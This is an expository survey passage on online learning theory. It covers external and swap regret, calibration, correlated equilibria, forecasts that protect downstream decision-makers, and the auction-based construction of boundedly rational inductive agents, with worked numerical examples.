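These conversions turn sublinear regret into convergence, but they need not preserve the best rates. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (2024) examines when they do. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) connects approachability to gradient equilibrium, which requires the average gradient of the losses to approach zero. For squared forecasting errors, the average forecast must approach the frequency of rain.

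### What a rival can claim afterwards

Suppose a rival takes an umbrella whenever it rained the day before, and does this for 10,000 days, while the player runs Hedge on ten strategies, including the rival's. The rival may finish ahead, but the total lead will be at most 107 on average. In a longer game the total lead may be larger, but the lead per day will shrink towards zero. A rival who changed strategy halfway through, or used one outside the ten, could do far better than the player.

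In a zero-sum game, where one side wins what the other loses, a bound on regret also limits the player's losses, even though regret measures the gap to the best fixed action and not money lost to the opponent. Every such game has a value v, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee by randomising. Against the opponent's actual moves, this optimal mixture of actions would have averaged at least v per round, so the best single action would have too. A no-regret player therefore averages at least v minus the regret per round.

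In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the value is zero. With a one-dollar stake, the payoffs range from −1 to 1, so Hedge's bound over 10,000 rounds is 148 dollars. No opponent can expect to win more than that, even one who knows the algorithm and remembers every move. Auer and colleagues prove a similar result for players who see only their own payoffs and know neither the payoff table nor the opponent's moves.

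Low regret is a weak guarantee if every strategy in the class does badly. Suppose rain and sun alternate and the class contains only "always take an umbrella" and "never take one". Both are wrong half the time, so a player who is also wrong half the time has no regret. Foster and colleagues consider regret bounds meaningless in such cases, and argue that without assumptions about the outcomes, there is no reason to expect the strategies in the class to do well.

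Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues accept that no method beats random guessing on most sequences. They are interested in sequences with a pattern that at least one strategy can exploit, where a good method has to find that strategy quickly. In the alternating weather example, we can add the strategy "predict the opposite of yesterday". Over 10,000 days, this raises Hedge's regret bound from 59 to 74 but lowers the player's expected number of mistakes from about 5,000 to at most 75.

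A more demanding comparison can also be made with changes to the player's own choices. Swap regret, for instance, measures how much the player would have gained by replacing each action, wherever it occurred, with another. Morrill calls play "hindsight rational" when none of the changes considered would have been worthwhile, and shows that in tasks with several successive decisions, the choice of which changes to consider makes an important difference in practice.

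## Swap regret and its link to calibration

A player can have no external regret and still have made an obvious mistake. Suppose two people play 900 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and both cycle through rock, paper and scissors in the same order, so every round is a tie. The first player would also have earned zero by playing any single action throughout, because the opponent played each action equally often, so the first player's external regret is zero. But whenever the first player chose rock, so did the opponent, and paper would have won. By replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, the first player would have won all 900 rounds.

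Swap regret measures the gain from such replacements. Let $a_t$ be the action the player chose in round t, and $u_t(b)$ the reward that action b would have earned in that round. For each action a, we look at the rounds in which the player chose a and find the action that would have earned the most in those rounds:

$$\text{swap regret}=\sum_a \max_b \sum_{t:\,a_t=a}\bigl(u_t(b)-u_t(a)\bigr).$$

In the example, the swap regret is 900. The internal regret is 300, because it allows only one replacement, such as playing paper instead of rock, and leaves the other choices alone. With N actions, swap regret is between one and N times the internal regret. As *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes, low swap regret also implies low external regret, because replacing every action with the same one is an allowed swap. If the player randomises, each action counts in proportion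 to its probability.

The example needs three actions. If the only choices are to take an umbrella or leave it, replacing "take it" with "leave it" everywhere gives the fixed strategy of never taking one, so a player with no external regret also has no swap regret.

### Acting on calibrated forecasts

Suppose someone uses the forecasts to choose among several actions, each with a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the weather. This user treats the forecast as the true chance of rain, picks the action with the highest expected reward, and always breaks ties the same way. We can bound the user's swap regret by the calibration error.

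Let U(a, q) be the average reward of action a over a set of days if it rains on a fraction q of them. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, U(a, q) changes by at most |f − p| when q changes from p to f. Now take the n(p) days on which the forecast was p, and let f be the fraction of them on which it rained. The user chose some action a on all of these days because no other action b has a higher expected reward at p. Therefore

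$$U(b,f)-U(a,f)\le \bigl(U(b,p)+|f-p|\bigr)-\bigl(U(a,p)-|f-p|\bigr)\le 2|f-p|.$$

Replacing a with b on these days gains at most 2n(p)|f − p|, which is twice their contribution to the calibration error. Summing over all forecasts gives

$$\text{swap regret}\le 2\times\text{calibration error}.$$

Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, prove the same kind of bound for external regret. Their constant is 4 because they let rewards range from −1 to 1.

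In *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, Fishelson and Mohri (2026) give the example of a planner who earns 100 dollars from a picnic on a dry day and loses 900 on a rainy one, while cancelling earns nothing. The planner should hold the picnic if the chance of rain is below 10%. Suppose the forecast was 5% on 1,000 days and it rained on 120 of them. The picnics lost 20,000 dollars in total, so the planner regrets not cancelling. If it had rained on only 90 of those days, the forecasts would still have been too low, but the planner would have had no regret.

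The proof covers even a user who could choose a separate replacement for each forecast. Swap regret allows only one replacement per action, so errors at different forecasts can cancel. If it rains more often than forecast on the 40% days and less often on the 60% days, the errors may not affect someone who takes an umbrella on all of these days. Noarov and colleagues use this to bound swap regret in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023). For each action, they take the days on which the user chooses it and measure the gap between the total of the forecasts and the number of rainy days. The user's swap regret is at most twice the sum of these gaps over all the actions.

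### Calibration from low swap regret

The converse treats forecasts as actions. A forecaster who states p when the outcome is y suffers the squared loss (p − y)². By the decomposition of the Brier score, the total loss on n days with the same forecast p, of which a fraction f were rainy, is

$$n(p-f)^2+n f(1-f).$$

Replacing p with f reduces the loss most, by n(f − p)², because it removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Swap regret under squared loss therefore equals the sum of n(f − p)² over all forecasts p.

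In the earlier example, it rained on 420 of the 1,000 days with a forecast of 30%. The total loss was 420 × 0.49 + 580 × 0.09 = 258. A forecast of 42% on those days would have reduced the loss to 243.6, a difference of 14.4, which equals 1,000 × 0.12².

The calibration error on these days is 120. In general, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$(\text{calibration error})^2\le T\times\text{swap regret under squared loss}.$$

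The two sides are equal when the forecaster uses only one forecast value, as in the example, where 120² = 1,000 × 14.4. If swap regret is sublinear in T, the calibration error is too, so a forecaster with no swap regret is calibrated.

A forecaster can have low external regret without being calibrated. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry ones does much better than any constant forecast, so the external regret is negative. But each forecast is off by 0.25, so the swap regret over 1,000 days is 1,000 × 0.25² = 62.5.

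Because of the square, swap regret of order √T guarantees only a calibration error of order at most $T^{3/4}$. To get the classical $T^{2/3}$ this way, the forecaster needs swap regret of order $T^{1/3}$, which is possible up to logarithmic factors. According to *Fast Rates for Swap-Agnostic Learning of Proper Losses* (2026), researchers first proved this swap regret rate for squared loss and later extended it to other smooth losses.

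Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret*, generalize the identity from the square to any convex function. The error (f − p)² then becomes the gap at f between the function and its tangent at p.

### One copy of Hedge for each action

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to turn a method with low external regret into one with low swap regret. The player runs N copies of Hedge, one for each action. Copy i searches for the best replacement for action i.

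In each round, copy i recommends action j with probability $q_{ij}$. The player then finds probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$ that satisfy

$$p_j=\sum_i p_i q_{ij}\quad\text{for every action } j.$$

The player chooses the probabilities $p_i$ so that playing each action i with probability $p_i$ is equivalent to picking copy i with probability $p_i$ and following its recommendation. Such probabilities always exist. For example, suppose the umbrella copy recommends taking an umbrella with probability 0.8, and the no-umbrella copy recommends taking one with probability 0.4. The player then takes an umbrella with probability 2/3, because 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3.

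After the round, copy i updates its weights using the losses multiplied by $p_i$. By Hedge's guarantee, the copy's recommendations lose at most $R_i$ more than any single action would have lost on the same share of the play. The condition on the probabilities makes the copies' losses add up to the player's own loss. So if we choose any replacement for each action and add up the N guarantees, we find that the player's swap regret is at most $R_1+\dots+R_N$.

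For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's usual regret bound is 107 per copy, or 1,070 in total. This total is too pessimistic, because a copy incurs little loss when the player rarely uses its action. A more careful analysis shows that swap regret is at most of order √(NT ln N). The average swap regret per round is then at most ε after about N ln N/ε² rounds, compared with about ln N/ε² for external regret. Low swap regret may be worth the extra rounds, partly because it limits how much an opponent who knows the algorithm can extract from the player.

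### Swap regret with very many actions

The factor N makes the method useless when there are too many actions to try. In 2023, two groups independently removed this factor for any fixed level of accuracy. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm, TreeSwap, that runs no-regret learners at different speeds.

For example, suppose 10,000 rounds are divided into blocks of 100. A slow learner chooses one action for each block, while a fast learner restarts every block and chooses an action each round. In each round, the player follows each learner with probability one half. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each learner's average external regret is at most ε.

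Replacing the slow learner's action in a block earns at most as much as the best fixed action for that block, which beats the fast learner by at most ε per round. The average gain from these replacements is therefore at most the fast learner's average reward minus the slow learner's, plus ε. Replacing the fast learner's actions gains at most 1 minus the fast learner's average reward. When we average the two bounds, the fast learner's reward cancels, leaving at most 1/2 + ε/2. With d levels of learners instead of two, the same cancellation leaves at most 1/d + ε.

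If each learner needs M rounds to reach regret ε, the whole game takes $M^d$ rounds. With N actions, swap regret is at most ε per round after about $(\ln N/\varepsilon^2)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds, where O(1/ε) means at most a constant times 1/ε. Peng and Rubinstein (2023) obtained a similar result in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*.

The number of rounds now depends on ln N, but it grows very quickly as the target regret ε shrinks. With a million actions and a target of 0.2, the construction needs about $10^{28}$ rounds, while Blum and Mansour's method needs about 350 million if we ignore constants. With $10^{100}$ actions, the construction needs about $4\times10^{40}$ rounds and Blum and Mansour's method about $6\times10^{103}$. The new result therefore matters mainly for theory and for enormous action sets. It also applies to regret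 computed from the player's probabilities in each round. If regret is computed from the actions drawn, any method needs on the order of N/ε² rounds.

Dagan and colleagues showed that no method can avoid both kinds of growth. Even against an oblivious adversary, the player needs either nearly N/ε² rounds or a number that is exponential in a power of 1/ε. Later papers found similar limits for structured choices:

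- *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) proves a nearly matching lower bound for decisions made in successive steps, as in a card game.
- *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) considers actions built from d components. Until the number of rounds is exponential in $d^{1/14}$, an adversary can force swap regret of order $T/(\log T)^6$, which is nearly linear.

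The player can guarantee lower swap regret if the problem has more structure or if regret is measured against fewer replacements. When actions are numbers in an interval and losses are convex, *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) achieves swap regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors, despite the infinite number of actions. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) proves that the best possible rate is of order d√T when actions have d coordinates and replacements must be linear functions of the action.

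### Correlated equilibrium

Two drivers approach a crossing, and each can go or wait. Waiting earns 0, going while the other driver waits earns 1, and if both go they crash and each gets −10. A traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver is equally likely to get green. If the other driver obeys the light, going on green earns 1 rather than 0, and waiting on red earns 0 rather than −10. Neither driver can therefore gain by disobeying the light, and each earns 0.5 on average.

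The light produces a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, explain it with an umpire who draws a combination of actions, one for each player, from a distribution that everyone knows, and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain on average by replacing any recommended action with another while the others follow their recommendations.

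In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently. At the crossing, the only Nash equilibrium that treats the drivers alike has each driver go with probability 1/11. Their average reward is then 0, and they sometimes crash.

Suppose the umpire picks one of the T past rounds at random and recommends to each player the action they took in that round. A player who replaces recommended actions with others gains, on average, the total those replacements would have gained over the T rounds, divided by T. If every player's swap regret is at most εT, no player can gain more than ε on average by disobeying, so the record of play is an approximate correlated equilibrium.

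If every player makes calibrated forecasts of the others' actions and chooses the best reply to those forecasts, everyone has low swap regret. Foster and Vohra proved that the frequencies of the players' joint actions then approach the set of correlated equilibria. The frequencies may keep moving within that set instead of settling on one equilibrium. The players don't need a mediator or an outside signal, because their actions become correlated through the history they share.

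Low external regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a player has to decide whether to follow the recommendation before hearing it. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the umpire picks one of the three actions with equal probability and recommends it to both players. Neither player can gain by committing to one action in advance, but a player who hears "rock" should play paper.

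The result requires players to break ties consistently. Foster and Vohra illustrate this with a game of matching pennies in which both players always forecast a 50% chance of heads, so either choice is a best reply. If both play heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the player who wants the coins to match wins every time. Calibration does not prevent the other player's large swap regret because it concerns the frequency of heads over all rounds with the same forecast, not separately over the rounds in which a player chose heads.

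Foster and Vohra also prove a converse: in almost every game, each correlated equilibrium can be reached through some calibrated forecasts. Calibration alone therefore cannot guarantee a Nash equilibrium. The exceptions to the converse depend on exact ties between actions. In one of their examples, two of a player's actions are equally good, and an equilibrium requires the player to alternate between them unpredictably, which a player who always breaks the tie the same way never does.

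TreeSwap makes approximate correlated equilibria easier to compute in large games. In a game whose decision tree has n branches, a complete plan must specify a choice for every situation, so the number of plans can be exponential in n. Dagan and colleagues showed that, for any fixed accuracy, an approximate correlated equilibrium can still be found in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Many researchers had suspected this was impossible.

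### One forecast for every user

A public forecaster usually does not know what people will use the forecasts for. Calibration protects every user, but its known rates are worse than √T. Kleinberg and colleagues asked whether forecasts can protect every user at a better rate.

A good Brier score does not guarantee that a user who follows the forecasts will do better than one who ignores them. In one example, it rains every day in the first half of the record and never in the second. The forecaster always predicts rain or dry weather with complete certainty and is right on 80% of the days in each half. The Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Each day, a user must bet on rain or on dry weather. A bet on rain wins 0.90 if it rains and loses 0.10 otherwise, while a bet on dry weather wins 0.10 if it stays dry and loses 0.90 otherwise. Over 1,000 days, a user who follows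 the forecasts earns 300, while one who always bets on rain earns 400.

The U-calibration error is the largest external regret of any user with bounded rewards. It can be small even if the calibration error is large. Suppose the forecasts in the earlier example, which all differ slightly from 50%, are above 50% on rainy days and below it on dry ones. The calibration error is still large, but no user would have done better with a constant forecast of 50%.

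There are infinitely many possible users, but it is enough to consider those who choose between two actions and switch at a threshold, such as someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 30%. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, up to a constant, every other user's loss is a weighted sum of these threshold losses, provided it is bounded. The largest regret among all such users is therefore at most twice the largest among threshold users. Their algorithm keeps the expected U-calibration error to order √T, the best possible rate even for a single known user.

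This rate is poor for some users. If it never rains, the algorithm still forecasts a 100% chance of rain with probability at least 11% on each of roughly the first √T days after day one. A user with squared loss therefore has regret of order √T, although forecasting the frequency so far would keep it to order ln T. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by adding random noise to the frequency so far. The variance of the noise on day t is about 1/t, so the variances add up to about ln T. This total is small enough to keep regret to order ln T for users with smooth losses, such as squared loss, and the noise also keeps regret to order √T for users with thresholds.

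All these guarantees concern external regret, so users may still wish they had replaced one action with another. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) shows how to limit every user's swap regret. For a single event, such as rain, the forecasts at which a given action is best always form an interval. By Noarov and colleagues' result, the forecaster therefore only needs to avoid bias over each interval as a whole, so errors at different forecasts within it may cancel.

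Low bias on every interval of forecasts is a far weaker requirement than calibration. A grid of 100 forecasts has 5,050 intervals but $2^{100}$ subsets. Ignoring smaller terms, the bias guarantee for E sets is of order √(T ln E). This gives √T up to logarithmic factors for intervals, and √(mT) for all subsets of a grid of m values, the same term as in the bound for Foster's calibration algorithm. Someone choosing between two actions with fixed rewards never switches back and forth as the forecast rises, whereas a price-based bettor may buy at 29%, sell at 30% and buy again at 31%.

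Roth and Shi's bound increases with the number of actions a user has. Hu and Wu removed this dependence in 2024, and their result also covers users with infinitely many actions, such as a forecaster scored by squared loss. The result is consistent with the known lower bound on calibration error, because swap regret of order √T under squared loss only guarantees that calibration error is at most of order $T^{3/4}$.

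Low swap regret is harder to guarantee for every user when each forecast consists of several numbers. With two numbers, the forecasts at which a given action is best for a user form a polygon. Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret*, divide these polygons into triangles and keep the forecasts' bias small on every possible triangle. For a user with k actions, this takes on the order of k triangles. In higher dimensions, the number of pieces grows quickly, so they instead consider every way in which a user with k actions could divide up the forecasts.

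The table lists the rates up to constants and logarithmic factors.

| Forecast | Regret over T rounds | Whom it protects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event | external, √T | every user with bounded rewards | Kleinberg and colleagues |
| One event with K outcomes | external, √(KT) | every user with bounded rewards | Luo and colleagues (2024) |
| One event | external, ln T | users with smooth losses, while all other bounded users still get √T | Frongillo and colleagues |
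| One event | swap, √T | every user with bounded rewards, however many actions they have | Hu and Wu |
| Two numbers | swap, √(kT) | every user with k actions, even if the forecaster does not know k | Rivkin and colleagues |
| d numbers | swap, d√(kT) | every user with at most k actions, if the forecaster knows k | Rivkin and colleagues |
| d numbers | swap, $T^{2/3}$ | users with at most k actions whose choices change smoothly with the forecast | Roth and Shi |

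Except in the last row, users choose the action that is best according to the forecast. In the rows for d numbers, the algorithms can take impractically long to compute a forecast.

Rivkin and colleagues argue that with more than one number, some dependence on k, the number of actions, is probably unavoidable. They construct a user with about T actions whose swap regret is related to the square of the calibration error. A good swap regret bound that held for any number of actions would therefore imply a major improvement in calibration.

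Forecasters may also use information about each round, such as air pressure. Their forecasts then have to compete with a class of N rules that use the same information. If the rules take values in a fixed finite set, a result described in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) gives swap regret of order √(T ln N), up to logarithmic factors, for all bounded users at once.

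### Calibration for many events at once

Full calibration remains useful when we know nothing about how people respond to the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain in each of d cities. To measure calibration, we group the days on which the entire list of forecasts was the same, then compare each city's forecast with how often it rained there. A group's error is the largest gap in any city, and we average these errors, weighting each group by its number of days.

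The older algorithms use a grid of possible lists of forecasts. With ten possible forecasts for each of 20 cities, the grid has $10^{20}$ points. The number of rounds these algorithms need is exponential in d, the length of the list. Peng's *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) avoids this for one event with d possible outcomes. The average error falls to ε after $d^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For any fixed ε, this number of rounds is polynomial in d.

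Fishelson and colleagues explained this result using the second link between swap regret and calibration. They ran TreeSwap with learners that forecast the average of past outcomes. Low swap regret under a suitable loss then makes the forecasts calibrated. But for d separate events, such as rain in d cities, their bound was still exponential in d.

In October 2026, Fishelson and Mohri removed the exponential dependence with a simpler method that needs $d^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds, both for d separate events and for one event with d outcomes. After each round, the forecaster stores a weighted average of the outcomes so far, with weights proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, starting with the most recent round. It then picks its next forecast at random from all the stored averages, using the same weights.

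Suppose a single city has rain, dry weather and rain on the first three days. The forecaster stores 100%, 25% and 78% in turn. On the fourth day, the forecaster predicts 78% with probability 0.65, 25% with probability 0.22 and 100% with probability 0.13.

Each stored forecast is an average of outcomes up to some day, and the forecaster uses it only after that day. The forecast's calibration error therefore depends on the difference between a weighted average of earlier outcomes and one of later outcomes. Nature can make this difference large for some stored forecasts, but Fishelson and Mohri prove that it can't do so for too many. The average error after T rounds is at most of order ln d/ln T.

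This guarantee improves very slowly. Going from a million rounds to a trillion only halves the bound. The constants are also large. For forecasts in a ball, where the rate does not depend on the dimension, the proof guarantees an error of 0.1 only after about $10^{123}$ rounds. The method may do much better in practice.

Calibration in high dimensions is unavoidably slow. If it were fast, a player could use calibrated forecasts to predict the losses of all d actions, choose the action with the lowest predicted loss, and reach low swap regret in fewer rounds than Dagan and colleagues' lower bound allows. Fishelson and colleagues used this argument to show that calibrating forecasts of one event with sufficiently many outcomes takes a number of rounds exponential in a power of 1/ε.

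Rivkin and colleagues' guarantee needs far fewer rounds when users have few actions. With $d = 20$ numbers, $k = 10$ actions and a target of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per round, it takes on the order of $d^2k/\varepsilon^2$, or 400,000 rounds, compared with $d^{1/\varepsilon}$, or about $10^{13}$. Both figures ignore constants and logarithms.

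## Bounded inductive agents: testing every hypothesis that promises more

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a criterion for decision-makers that uses only the rewards they actually received. It calls an agent that meets this criterion a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA. Regret, by contrast, also depends on the rewards that other choices would have brought, which the agent may never see.

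The theory of bounded inductive agents starts from a weakness of the Bayesian theory of choice, which assumes that the agent knows every logical and mathematical fact. Suppose the agent can have 0.6 for certain, or a bet that pays 1 if the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The Bayesian theory offers no guidance except to calculate the digit, which is probably beyond any computer. If nobody can predict such digits better than a coin toss, the sensible choice seems to be the 0.6.

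Oesterheld and colleagues require only that an agent who faces many decisions learn to make them well in the long run. An agent betting on digits, for example, may bet badly on the first thousand. They don't try to say what a limited agent should do in any single case, which they think no theory could do.

### Estimates and promises

In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory defines a reward only for the chosen option, whereas in the bandit problem the other options also have rewards, which the agent doesn't see. The agent aims for the highest reward in the current round, even if that makes later rounds worse.

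The agent also estimates the reward it will receive. A hypothesis likewise recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. As with fixed strategies, every guarantee applies to a particular class of hypotheses, such as all programs of up to 8 megabytes. Most of the theorems concern efficiently computable hypotheses, which a computer can evaluate within a time limit that may grow with the round number.

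The criterion has two conditions. The first, no overestimation, requires that the estimates $e_t$ do not exceed the rewards $r_t$ on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\le 0.$$

We can treat the estimate as the price of a share that pays that round's reward. Someone who sells a share in every round gains $e_t-r_t$ each time, and the condition prevents this one bettor from making a steady profit. Calibration is much more demanding because it protects against every bettor who uses the price to decide whether to buy or sell. Suppose the agent always bets on a digit of π and alternates between estimates of 0 and 1. Its average estimate of 0.5 matches its average reward, so it doesn't overestimate. But after 1,000 rounds its calibration error is about 500, and a bettor who buys at 0 and sells at 1 gains an average of 0.5 per round.

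The condition also allows estimates that are far too low. An agent that always estimates 0 meets it whatever it chooses, so the condition alone does not restrict choices.

### When the agent may reject a hypothesis

A hypothesis outpromises the agent in a round if its promise is higher than the agent's estimate. The agent then counts as rejecting the hypothesis, and the second condition requires the agent to have evidence for the rejection.

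The evidence comes from tests, which are rounds in which the agent chose the option that the hypothesis recommended. A test set M is any set of such rounds. If the hypothesis promised $h_t$ in round t, its record on M after T rounds is

$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t).$$

The agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis only finitely many times, or if the hypothesis's record tends to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it. A BRIA is an agent that does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis in the class.

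Suppose a hypothesis falls short of its promises by 50 in total on its early tests and keeps them exactly on all later ones. Its record stays at −50, so the agent cannot reject it forever. The agent never has to test a hypothesis that promises no more than the agent's own estimate. For example, if one option gives a reward of 1/3 and another gives 2/3, an agent that estimates 2/3 can ignore a hypothesis that recommends the first option and promises 1/3.

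The two conditions constrain the estimates in opposite directions. An agent that always estimates 1 rejects no hypothesis, but it overestimates unless its rewards average 1. Always estimating 0 rules out overestimation, but the agent then rejects every hypothesis that promises more than 0, even when following it would yield the promised reward.

### Betting on remote digits of π

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a sequence of bets. In round t, the agent can take a sure payment $x_t$ or a bet that pays the $2^t$th binary digit of π. The digit's position doubles every round, so calculating it directly soon takes too long. They know of no proof that guessing the nth digit better than chance requires on the order of n steps, so the example assumes the agent cannot predict these digits.

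The first hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly $x_t$. The reward always equals the promise, so the hypothesis's record is zero on every test set and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least $x_t$. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must be at least the average of $x_t$ in the long run. An agent that always takes the sure payment would satisfy this bound.

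The second hypothesis recommends the bet and promises a little less than one half, say 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis yield 0.5 on average, so its record rises by about 0.01 per test. The record therefore cannot tend to minus infinity, and the agent's estimate must eventually stay at 0.49 or more. The same argument works for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so the estimates must be at least one half in the limit.

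The margin matters because with a promise of exactly one half, the record would fluctuate like the winnings from betting on a fair coin and keep reaching new lows. The agent could then reject the hypothesis infinitely often by rejecting it only when the record is at a new low.

Together, the hypotheses force the estimate to be at least max(1/2, $x_t$) in the limit, so the average reward must be at least the average of this maximum. If the sure payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, that average is 0.55 per round, whereas always taking the sure payment earns 0.45 and always betting earns 0.50. An agent that can't predict the digits can reach 0.55 only by betting when the payment is 0.3 and taking the payment when it is 0.6, in all but a share of rounds that shrinks to zero.

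The agent switches between the bet and the payment by comparing the two hypotheses' promises in each round, so neither hypothesis needs to contain the switching rule. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld contrasts this with regret minimisation, which generally learns only which single expert is best. A hypothesis can specialise in a rare kind of decision and promise nothing the rest of the time. Suppose there are ten kinds of day and five specialised hypotheses for each. A BRIA that covers these 50 hypotheses does at least as well as the best combination of those that keep their promises. To get the same result from external regret, the class would need a fixed strategy for each of the $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, combinations.

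### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by giving each hypothesis an account of virtual money and holding an auction in every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or all its wealth if it has less than that.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and states the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the round's reward.
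4. Every hypothesis receives an allowance.

Each hypothesis's allowance must add up to infinity over time, so that bad luck in a few early tests never permanently excludes a good hypothesis. But the total allowance per round, averaged over rounds, must go to zero. An allowance of $1/(n i^2)$ for hypothesis i in round n satisfies both requirements.

This example uses invented figures and three hypotheses. "Sure" and "Digit" are the two from the previous example, except that Digit promises 0.45. "Dud" recommends a third option, which always gives a reward of 0, and promises 1. Each hypothesis starts with a wealth of 1 and receives an allowance of 0.12/n in round n. Each group of three numbers lists Dud, Sure and Digit in that order.

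| Round | Sure payment | Bids | Winner | Reward | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00, 0.60, 0.45 | Dud | 0 | 0.12, 1.12, 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.12, 0.30, 0.45 | Digit | 1 | 0.18, 1.18, 1.73 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.18, 0.60, 0.45 | Sure | 0.60 | 0.22, 1.22, 1.77 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.22, 0.30, 0.45 | Digit | 0 | 0.25, 1.25, 1.35 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.25, 0.60, 0.45 | Sure | 0.60 | 0.27, 1.27, 1.37 |

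Dud wins the first auction and loses everything. It can win again only when its accumulated allowance exceeds the best competing bid. If the other two can always cover their bids, this happens in round 26, then around round 1,090, then around round 46,000. Dud wins infinitely often, but the average loss per round goes to zero.

Hypotheses that promise too much therefore run out of money, while others outbid those that promise too little. Oesterheld compares this to a market in which competition removes the profit margin. If an option is certain to pay 0.6 and enough hypotheses can compute this, the winning bid will be 0.6 and the winner will break even.

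### Why the auction produces a BRIA

The proof that the agent doesn't overestimate uses the hypotheses' total wealth. In each round, the winning hypothesis pays the estimate and receives the reward, so total wealth changes by $r_t-e_t$ plus the allowances. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so its wealth never falls below zero. The total overestimation is therefore at most the sum of the allowances.

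In the example, the hypotheses receive 3.82 in total over the five rounds, including their starting wealth, and have 2.92 left. The difference, 0.90, is the agent's total overestimation, since its estimates add up to 3.10 and its rewards to 2.20. In general, the overestimation per round goes to zero because the average allowance does.

For coverage, take a hypothesis that the agent rejects infinitely often, and let its test set be the rounds in which it won. Whenever the agent rejects it, its promise is higher than the winning bid. It must therefore have been too poor to bid its full promise, so its wealth was below 1. Its wealth consists of its allowance so far plus its gains and losses in the rounds it won. Its record is no higher than those net gains, because its promises were at least as high as its bids. At each rejection, therefore,

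$$\text{record}<1-\text{total allowance so far}.$$

The total allowance grows without limit, so the record tends to minus infinity, as coverage requires. Each test can lower the record by at most 1, so there must be infinitely many tests.

The proof does not establish how quickly the agent learns. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says this depends mainly on how soon a good hypothesis gets enough money and how much money goes to bad ones in the meantime. The calculations below show this trade-off for two possible allowances when every hypothesis starts with no money.

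| Allowance for hypothesis i in round n | Maximum overestimation per round after a million rounds | Rounds until hypothesis 10 has received 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1/(n i^2)$ | 0.000024 | about 3 × $10^{21}$ |
| $1/(\sqrt n\, i^2)$ | 0.0033 | about 660 |

With the first allowance, the agent wastes almost nothing on bad hypotheses, but the tenth hypothesis on the list has practically no effect. The second allowance is much more practical, though hypothesis number 1,000 still takes about 60 billion rounds to receive 0.5.

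### The agent needs slightly more computing power

The auction can handle an infinite list of hypotheses because a new one can join in each round, so only finitely many are active at any time. In each round, the agent evaluates the active hypotheses, finds the highest bid and updates the accounts. If each hypothesis takes at most on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent takes on the order of g(t)q(t) steps, where q(t) must grow without limit but can do so extremely slowly.

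A BRIA needs more computing time than its hypotheses if, in infinitely many rounds, it has at least two options and estimates less than 1. Suppose it needed no more time than they do. A hypothesis could then run the agent's program and, in each of these rounds, recommend an option the agent doesn't choose and promise 1. This hypothesis would promise more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, but the agent would have no evidence against it, because testing it requires following its recommendation in one of these rounds.

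Nature can defeat a deterministic forecaster in the same way, by simulating it and choosing outcomes that contradict its forecasts. A BRIA can avoid this without randomising if simulating it takes more computation than its hypotheses can use.

### Which rewards a BRIA secures

The argument about the sure payment generalises to any payoff that a hypothesis can identify and guarantee. Suppose an efficient rule can find, in every round, an option that pays at least $L_t$ if taken, and can calculate $L_t$. Then the average reward of a BRIA that covers all efficiently computable hypotheses will, in the limit, be at least the average of $L_t$. The proof is the same, using the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises $L_t$.

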